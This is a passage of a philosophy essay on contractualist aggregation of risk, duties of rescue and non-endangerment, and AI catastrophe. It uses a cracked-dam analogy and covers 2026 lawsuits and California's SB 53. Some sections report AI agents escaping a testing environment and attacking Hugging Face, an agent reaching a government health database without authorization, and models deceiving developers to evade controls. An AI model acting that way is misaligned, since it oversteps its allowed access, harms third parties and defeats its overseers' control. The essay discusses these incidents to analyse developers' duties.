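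Another commenter suggested that deaths could always be relevant to other deaths, whatever their probability, so that we may add up the claims of people who need bednets. Fischer agreed with this kind of reply. But if we may add up claims against death however small the risk, we may also add up the claims of the people whom AI research would protect, and the report's main argument against that research fails. To keep the argument, Fischer would need a threshold that includes the risk of dying for lack of a bednet but excludes the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a threshold placed between the two could seem ad hoc.

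A further objection to the ex ante view itself uses a case in which two missiles are circling the Earth and we can shoot down only one. The first will kill Bob, who is alone in a large field. The second will kill 1,000 people in large cities, but nobody knows which 1,000. If a billion people live in large cities, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, so Bob's claim is a million times as strong as anyone else's. On the ex ante view, we should save Bob and let 1,000 people die. The commenter who proposed the case considers this clearly false and notes that we could raise the number of deaths to a billion.

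Fischer replied that this problem is "bad but not a dealbreaker." He thinks our moral judgments conflict so deeply that every theory has some terrible implications, and that people who insist on perfect consistency usually end up accepting things they once found horrifying. He would keep the ex ante view as one of several, because it expresses the idea that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable. He wanted to show only that anyone who gives contractualism some credence should probably not spend everything on preventing extinction.

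The missiles are a serious problem for Frick's version of the ex ante view, unless his exception for large losses of life applies. Steuwer would have to favor Bob only if it were still a matter of chance where the second missile will land. On the ex post view, there are 1,000 full-strength claims against one, so we should shoot down the second missile in either case. But the example doesn't show that Arthur should fund the AI research, because the second missile will certainly kill 1,000 people, whereas the catastrophe in Arthur's case will almost certainly never happen.

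### Francis's argument from small risks

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) tries to close that gap. In Francis's example, 100 Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. We know everyone's name, and we can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 lives on average. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favor saving the Texans, for the reasons Curran gives, but Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers.

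Francis begins his argument with a different choice. A lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random, and they will die unless we save them. We can save either them or Ted, a Californian. Francis thinks we must save the 800. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being picked, so a claim against a risk that small must be able to count against Ted's claim, even though Ted is certain to die without our help.

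Now suppose the lottery has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing all eight million New Yorkers and otherwise kills none. Each New Yorker's risk is the same as before. Francis holds that the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on whether we would satisfy other people's claims along with it. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore still count, and together they outweigh those of the 100 Texans. The same reasoning supports funding the AI research, because Arthur's 100 million small claims are worth 50 lives and the patients' claims only ten.

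Francis bases this principle on the usual objection to aggregation, which is that nobody suffers the sum of a billion people's headaches. That objection fails if a claim too weak to count on its own can count because many other people have similar claims.

He uses the same principle against the ex post view. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. There is a 99 percent chance that somebody will die, so the broken fingers are irrelevant on the ex post view. But if only one man, Bill, held a ticket, we could surely let him run that tiny risk to prevent so many broken fingers. The ex post view therefore counts the broken fingers against Bill's risk when he is alone, but not when others run the same risk. Francis considers this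 a form of the aggregation that deontologists wanted to avoid.

To explain how a small risk of death can outweigh certain death but not rule out a claim about a broken finger, Francis separates three things that philosophers usually treat as one thing, the strength of a claim. How much a claim adds to the total and whether it makes weaker claims irrelevant both depend on its holder's average loss. But whether it stays relevant beside a stronger claim depends on how badly its holder would be harmed if things went wrong. The New Yorkers' claims stay relevant because the New Yorkers could die. The claim of the islander under the flight path doesn't make the passengers' convenience irrelevant, because his average loss is tiny. Francis therefore avoids Curran's objection to letting small risks of death count.

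Francis's view also has an awkward result. Suppose one randomly chosen Californian will die unless we intervene, but we could use the same resources to prevent a migraine for everyone in Texas. If there are enough Texans, on his view we should prevent the migraines, because each Californian has at most a tiny claim to our help.

Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. The screens in aircraft seats make up roughly 0.003 to 0.01 percent of the world economy, so if they cause a proportional share of pollution, making them kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think we clearly have to stop making them. Many more would think so if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. Francis takes this to show that we see a difference between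 deaths that fall on people by chance and deaths of particular people. But it might show only that we rarely think about the harm our entertainment does.

Curran's example of Harry remains a difficulty for Francis. If a tiny risk doesn't justify Harry's refusing to cross the road, it may seem odd that the same risk gives someone else a claim that counts against a dying patient. But as with Tony Hope's rescue party of 100,000, what one person has to accept is a poor guide to what many people have to accept together. If 100 million people each took an independent one-in-two-million risk to save ten patients, about 50 of them would die.

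Anyone who thinks Arthur should treat the patients, but still allows some claims to be added together, must reject one of Francis's two premises. Supporters of the ex ante view can deny that we must save 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted, though few people will find that easy to deny. Supporters of the ex post view can accept that premise and reject the other, saying that a claim's relevance depends on whether other people would die too. They would then need a new explanation of why a billion headaches can't outweigh a death.

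### When the risk is large and everyone shares it

Suppose Arthur could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point for all eight billion people alive, say from 10 percent to 9 percent. That would save 80 million lives on average, compared with ten for the medical procedure. Each person's claim would be one-hundredth as strong as a patient's, instead of one two-millionth as strong.

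| View | Cut of one in two million for 100 million people | Cut of one percentage point for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Research | Research |
| Ex ante, no aggregation | Patients | Patients |
| Ex ante, partial aggregation | Patients | Research, if a 1 percent risk of death is relevant to certain death |
| Ex post, no aggregation | Patients | Patients |
| Ex post, partial aggregation | Patients | Research, if a 1 percent chance of saving anyone is enough |
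| Francis | Research | Research |

Without aggregation, Arthur would still have to treat the patients, even if there were only one, because a hundredth of a claim is weaker than a whole one. A view that puts treating one patient before preventing 80 million expected deaths is very hard to believe, and Frick would presumably appeal to his exception for large losses of life. The view also faces a problem like the one Rüger raised about the trapped miner. Before anyone fell ill, all eight billion people, including the future patients, would have preferred the research. It lowers each person's risk of death by one in 100, whereas a policy of treating ten people chosen by chance lowers it by only one in 800 million.

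The verdict probably changes on the ex ante view with partial aggregation. The risk in Arthur's original case is about that of five average car trips, and Harry could hardly justify letting a child choke to avoid it. A 1 percent risk is about that of 100,000 trips. Many people would admire Harry for crossing the road at that risk but wouldn't say he had to. Curran's test therefore gives no reason to ignore the claims of the eight billion. It doesn't prove that those claims are relevant, because she presents permission to refuse only as a necessary condition for relevance. If they are relevant, however, they easily outweigh the patients' claims.

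The ex post view with partial aggregation is harder to apply. There is still a 99 percent chance that Arthur's donation will make no difference, so he can't tell the patients that he expects to save anybody else. If that is why funding the research is disrespectful to them, it is still disrespectful. But Curran suggests in her chapter that partial aggregation could justify a disaster program with a 70 percent chance of saving lives. Some lower chance must also be enough, and it seems strange to ignore a 1 percent chance of saving everyone who is alive.

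The larger reduction, a full percentage point, is also more than three times the 0.3-point benefit that the commenter assumed for a vulnerable person who receives a bednet. Even someone who never adds different people's claims together should then prefer the AI research to bednets, though not to an operation for a dying patient. In its report, Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk "clearly beats" global poverty work on contractualist grounds too if the probability of extinction is high enough and a donor can reduce it by enough.

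### How much one project can change

Published estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at about one in ten over the next 100 years. Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022) reprints that figure beside Ord's estimates of about one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in a million for an asteroid or comet. In the same issue, Johannes Kattan warns readers not to mistake such numbers for statistical results and reports that one critic considers the AI figure too high. Rethink Priorities notes "massive disagreement" about the chance of extinction from AI in the next several decades, with many estimates quite low.

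Ord's estimate is also older than the AI systems now in use, and it measures a different risk from the one in Arthur's case. Ord counts any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if some people survive it. Some of the danger also falls late in the century, when many people alive today will have died of other causes. The chance that AI will kill a particular person alive now could therefore be well below one in ten even if Ord is right.

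Even if everyone alive does have a 10 percent risk of being killed by AI, it doesn't follow that Arthur can lower it by a percentage point, which would mean removing a tenth of the danger. Rethink Priorities mentions a common assumption that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. For eight billion people, that would save 800,000 lives on average, but each person's claim would be one ten-thousandth as strong as a patient's. A risk of that size is about the same as that of 1,000 car trips. It isn't clear whether Harry could refuse to take that risk to save a child, so it is also unclear whether claims this small would be relevant.

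A single donor would usually achieve even less. Suppose $10 billion of research would lower the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, every dollar contributes equally, and $1 million would treat the ten patients. A donor who gives $1 million to the research lowers each person's risk by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average. Each person's claim to that donation is a millionth as strong as a patient's. But if we judge the whole $10 billion at once, each person's claim to the research is a hundredth as strong as the claim of each of the 100,000 patients the money could have treated.

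With partial aggregation, it might then be right for governments to fund the entire program but wrong for a donor to pay for any ten-thousandth of it. In both comparisons, research saves an average of 800 lives for every patient treated. If we refuse to add small claims, we need some way to decide how much spending to judge together. Curran sees a related problem with judging whole programs, because a useless project could be justified by the successful ones around it. We could require each project to contribute something, but measuring each contribution is what produced the tiny claims.

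None of this depends on who created the danger, though the people building AI systems may have stricter duties than a philanthropist who only has money to give.

### People who do not exist yet

Longtermists would add the claims of people who will live in later centuries. In her chapter, Curran assumes for the sake of argument that these people have the same kind of claims as people alive today. She still thinks their claims to most of what we can do for them are extremely weak, because we can rarely change their prospects with any confidence. We might reliably leave them money in a trust or bring progress forward by a few years, but faster progress would probably do each person only a little good.

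Marina Moreno, in Intergenerational Justice Review, points out that numbers can matter even to someone who refuses to add up different people's claims. If most people who will ever live are still to come, the worst-off person will probably be one of them, and so will the person we could benefit most. But that person's claim is strong only if we ignore how likely we are to succeed in helping. Moreno concludes that a strict refusal to add claims probably doesn't support longtermism.

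Extinction raises a different problem because it would prevent later generations from existing. Curran assumes that the size of the future population stays fixed, so her argument doesn't cover this loss. Rethink Priorities considers it but argues that any particular possible person is so unlikely to be conceived that she has almost no claim. On the ex post view, we could instead speak of the first person born in 2150, whoever that turns out to be, who is far more likely to exist. But if humanity dies out before then, no such person will exist to complain that we chose to treat the patients. This difficulty doesn't arise for the eight billion people alive now, who would lose their lives.

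## Which duty an AI catastrophe calls on, and whose it is

Suppose a power company owns a dam above a town of 10,000 people and keeps raising the water behind it, because a fuller reservoir lets it generate more electricity to sell. An engineer finds a crack in the dam and estimates a one-in-ten chance that it will burst some night in the next ten years and drown everyone in the town. Lowering the water would remove the danger but cost the company most of its profits.

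This is a prevention case because nobody is in the water yet, but it differs from the pond fence in ways that also matter for AI.

| Feature | Cracked dam | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Any night in ten years, or never | Disputed: very soon, decades away, or never |
| Proximity | The company and the town are both near the dam | Developers are near the systems, which could reach people anywhere |
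| Identified victims | The whole town, if the dam bursts | Everyone alive, if all would die; otherwise nobody can say who |
| Risk to each person | One in ten | The same as the chance of a catastrophe if all would die, lower if not |
| Last chance | When the crack becomes too wide to repair | Perhaps when people lose control of the systems, before anyone has died |
| Possible helpers | The company, dam inspectors, the town | A few companies, many governments, and billions of people who can each do very little |

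If the dam bursts, everyone in the town will drown. The residents aren't statistical victims, because we know who would die, but they aren't identified victims either, because probably none of them will. The same is true of everyone alive if an AI catastrophe would kill us all. A smaller catastrophe would be more like the pond. If a plague that someone designed with the help of AI killed 100 million people, one person in 80 would die, and nobody could say beforehand who. A one-in-ten chance of such a plague would give each person a one-in-800 risk of dying from it.

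People disagree most about imminence. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) notes that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on global catastrophes, acknowledged that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent" risk of that kind. By contrast, the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If delay makes no moral difference in itself, it matters more that the loss would be irreversible than that it could happen soon. Our last chance to prevent the deaths might come long before they occur, as it does for the visitor who can reach the loose grille only before the reservoir fills.

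### What the earlier positions imply about the dam

Miller would probably not call the cracked dam a rescue case, because a hiker who notices the crack has found a threat rather than a person in danger, and she can call an inspector. For Igneski, the hiker would have a perfect duty only if the situation determined what she must do, for instance if she alone could open the floodgates and had one chance to do it. Weinrib would leave the repair to public institutions as long as they had time to act.

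On Frick's view, each resident has a claim about a tenth as strong as a drowning child's. On Steuwer's, the strength of the claims depends on the state of the crack. If it is already so deep that the dam cannot last ten years, all the residents are doomed and have full-strength claims, even though the engineer doesn't know it. If the outcome still depends on chance, their claims are weaker. Kelleher and Pummer would give more weight to the 1,000 lives that a repair would save on average, and would probably put the repair ahead of saving one child from a pond.

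Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". If he is right, nobody is doomed yet in Steuwer's sense, but some people have much more control over the danger than others. We can't tell from any of the six features who created that danger.

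### The duty not to endanger others

The dam company has a duty to lower the water because it is endangering the residents, not because they need its help. Its duty is therefore not one of rescue or beneficence. Miller classes rescue as a positive duty, which requires a person to act and not merely to refrain from causing harm. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* he notes that libertarian and Kantian philosophers tend to think we owe strangers only negative duties as a matter of justice, unless we have made a contract or taken on a role like a lifeguard's. Someone who thinks this can deny that the walker owes the drowning child a rescue and still hold that the company must stop endangering the town.

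The duty also leaves less choice than beneficence does. The visitor at the grille might be free to pay for vaccines instead, but the company can't keep raising the water and make up for it by saving more people in another town. Cost is also a weaker excuse for the company than for a rescuer, who may refuse to give up most of what she owns to save a stranger. The company has little ground to object to losing profits that it earns by putting the town at risk.

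Developers are in the same position as the dam company if their systems create the risk of a catastrophe. Four nonprofit groups made that argument when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". That phrase could cover outcomes much less bad than everyone dying, so his figure isn't an estimate of each person's risk of death.

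The nonprofits also cite a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. People who impose risks often justify them by promising to pay for any damage. A dam company can insure itself and compensate the families of the dead, but nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. This remedy fits a duty not to endanger, because it would require the companies to stop doing something, not just spend more on safety research. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves recursively. As of November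 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

A duty not to endanger can't forbid every risk, or nobody could drive a car. The developers' best defense is that the people they put at risk also stand to gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Frick would permit giving a million children the risky vaccine because it improves each child's prospects. AI would pass the same test if it lowered each person's risk of dying from disease by more than it raised their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

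The gains and risks differ from person to person. For a 70-year-old with an incurable cancer, a fast cure might be worth a one-in-ten risk of death. A healthy ten-year-old would gain much less from having the cure five years earlier, and could lose seventy years of life.

Comparing people's claims one at a time could even favor building AI faster. If the cancer patient will certainly die without an AI-designed drug, her claim is stronger than that of any healthy person who faces a one-in-ten risk. But most deontologists would resist this conclusion. They hold that we may not seriously endanger one person merely because someone else needs the benefit more, which is also why they forbid a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for his organs. The philanthropist Arthur did not face this restriction when he chose between patients and AI safety research, because neither choice would have endangered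 anyone.

### Whether it matters that others would build it

Developers often say that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In July 2026, AI company employees made a similar point in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", writing that "each company—and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

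One version of this argument is that stopping would make no difference, which is a poor excuse for endangering people. A hired killer can't defend himself by saying that his client would have found somebody else, and the dam company can't raise the water just because a rival would have done so. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes the nonprofits complaining that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also argues that the future of AI is not inevitable, because regulation can reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

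Amodei's argument is stronger because he says Anthropic's existence makes things better. He argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". Its safety methods can spread to other companies, and its reputation helps it hire. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. In the dam example, a careful company has bought the dam from a reckless one and keeps the water lower than the old owner would have. The residents are still at risk, but they have no reason to wish the sale had never happened.

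The defense works only if the company removes more risk than it adds. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, although he thinks the record supports Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These points are a good reason not to let the company judge its own effect on risk, though they don't show that Amodei is wrong. Amodei partly accepts this, since he proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access.

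Each of several companies could believe that it is more careful than the rest, and could be right that its own departure would make things slightly worse. Together they might still create a much greater danger than if they had all agreed to stop. If competition prevents a company from reducing the danger, the company ought to seek an agreement with its competitors and keep to it. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to slow development are probably "the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

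But agreements carry legal risks. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies may therefore need a government's permission to cooperate, or a law that applies to all of them.

AI companies can still do something alone. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay at Anthropic. These cases show that a company can slow down for a while despite the competition, but not that it could stop for years without losing its place to a less careful competitor.

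### Foreseeable harm and who should pay to prevent it

California's suit against OpenAI also concerns the danger a developer creates, but it starts from an event that has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, left their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

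The state's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable". They allege that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, deliberately removed or left out safeguards during testing, and used a testing environment with flaws the agents could exploit. Foreseeability helps establish a duty here, as imminence does in a rescue. A stranger has little reason to act until she comes across someone in trouble, but a developer must consider what its systems might do before running them, even if the harm is years away.

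The lawyers also argue that governments, businesses and internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. Neighbors can reasonably share the cost of the pond fence, because nobody put the pond there to make money. But they would have a strong complaint if they had to pay for a flood wall because a company was overfilling its reservoir.

California calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to the title of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In California law, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The idea suits an AI catastrophe because it doesn't require identifying a particular victim beforehand.

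OpenAI could reply that developers have to test models without safeguards to find out how dangerous they are. That seems right, just as engineers must load a dam to learn whether it will hold. But engineers shouldn't do this while people live below the dam if they can test it safely another way. A victory for California would not settle what developers owe in the case of extinction, because a company may be at fault for a careless test without being obliged to stop building more capable models altogether.

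### Why governments have a stricter duty than donors

The dam's owner has the first duty to lower the water, but the residents also expect the government to inspect the dam. One traditional argument is that people submit to laws and taxes partly so that the state will protect their basic rights. Miller denies that such a contract explains a stranger's duty to rescue, but this doesn't affect the argument about governments, because they have taken on a protective role that strangers have not.

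A government that neglects a known danger therefore does something worse than a donor who supports a different charity. Unlike a company or donor, it can also require all the companies in its territory to slow down together. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing this. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this request as one for the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, which is less than asking for a slowdown now.

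Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a broader control on the pace of development. But he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The best reply to the claim that governments have to stop the danger, whatever they have to give up, is that a government that restrains only its own companies might leave its citizens exposed to AI from abroad, with less influence over how others build it. The strength of this reply depends on which danger is greater. If a foreign rival would use AI to dominate other countries, staying ahead could protect people. If any country's AI might escape control and kill everyone, staying ahead protects nobody, and a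 government can keep its own citizens safe only by reaching an agreement with its rivals. Amodei favors both safety talks with China and continued export controls, so he doesn't treat the two dangers as mutually exclusive.

Governments also have duties to people who are ill now. Like a public insurer, a legislature must be fair to everyone it serves, so it can't spend its whole health budget on preventing disasters. But these duties count less against regulation than against spending, because requiring a company to test its own systems takes little money from hospitals.

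### California's law and imminent risk

California has a law on these dangers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) combines duties to prevent harm with special rules for emergencies.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as one in which the model gives expert help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The harm need not be imminent, so large developers have duties under the law before anyone is in danger. They must publish a plan for managing these risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks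 from models they use internally.

Imminence matters once something has gone wrong. A developer normally has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline is sensible because a report after 15 days may be too late for anyone to help, and it does not imply that a later death matters less.

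But the 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents. The law recognizes four kinds, and three of them require harm to have already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has escaped and will probably disable a hospital's equipment tonight. If the model has hurt no one so far and hasn't deceived the developer, the 24-hour rule doesn't seem to apply, even though people may be about to die. Under a similar rule, the dam company would have to report a crack within a day only if the crack had already injured someone or its instruments had given false readings.

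The attack on Hugging Face exposed a similar gap. California said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI itself later asked the state to strengthen its AI safety law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

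SB 53, too, is mainly about informing the authorities. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the people at risk may never see them. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That is close to a duty not to endanger others, but the law does not make it a requirement.

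### What a bystander owes

Most people don't build advanced AI or govern those who do. On Miller's view, when several people could carry out a rescue, the group holds the duty until it divides the work fairly. Billions of people could do something about AI, and nobody has divided the work among them. At most, each person has a duty to do a fair share, perhaps by paying taxes for inspectors or supporting reasonable laws. Doing more would fall under beneficence, which leaves people free to help in other ways instead.

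Singer would object that the residents will still drown if everyone waits for a fair division of labor. This is a good reason to do more than one's share when that would help. But few bystanders can do anything about AI comparable to a lone walker saving the child in the pond. Those who can are like an engineer who alone knows about the crack. She has to report it, and giving to charity doesn't excuse her from doing so.

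The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" know more about the danger than most people do, and many of them help to create it, so they aren't ordinary bystanders either. They are more like engineers who work the dam's pumps while asking the government for a way to slow the pumps down. Their request is useful, but it doesn't settle whether each of them may keep working. An employee might argue, as Amodei does about Anthropic, that a replacement would be less careful. That argument is more plausible for someone who tests models for dangerous behavior than for someone who makes them more capable.

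Bystanders to an AI catastrophe also differ from the walker because they are potential victims. When they press developers to stop, they are demanding protection for themselves as well as being generous to others. If Miller's non-swimmer may threaten a man's camera to make him save a bather, people at risk from a company's conduct have at least as good a reason to seek a court order against it.

### People whom AI already harms

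Some critics think so much attention to future catastrophes is unfair to people who need help now. Jecker and colleagues made this argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024, saying that public warnings about AI causing human extinction were diverting attention from immediate problems such as false information, threats to privacy and biased decisions. For example, they cited a preliminary study in which the AI model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender.

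They were also suspicious of warnings from technology companies, which profit from AI and so have a conflict of interest when they tell the public which of its dangers matter most. Jecker and colleagues still wanted people to consider the risk of extinction, but alongside AI's benefits, its present harms, and other threats such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

A patient who gets the wrong treatment because of a biased model is a particular person who needs help today. The argument is quite strong if rescue takes priority over prevention. It is also strong on the ex ante view when the alternative is a donation that barely lowers anyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. But much of the article is about longtermism and people in the distant future, which doesn't address the claims of people alive now who could die in a catastrophe.

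Events in 2026 have also made it harder to separate present harms from future ones. The nonprofits' complaint describes an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. Such access is both a present threat to patients' privacy and evidence that developers can't reliably control their systems. Swenson describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups, so concern about catastrophe is no longer confined to the executives and longtermists whom Jecker and colleagues had in mind. But losing control of an agent that steals data is only weak evidence about the probability of extinction, and the victims of biased medical advice may still get less attention than they deserve.

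The objection is strongest against donors and research funders, who have to divide a limited budget. It is much weaker against developers. A company that sells a biased medical model and also endangers everyone has two duties not to harm people, and it can't use one to excuse neglecting the other. Jecker and colleagues also call it inconsistent to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. That may be a fair criticism of a government, but a developer isn't entitled to keep increasing the risk it creates just because other risks are neglected.
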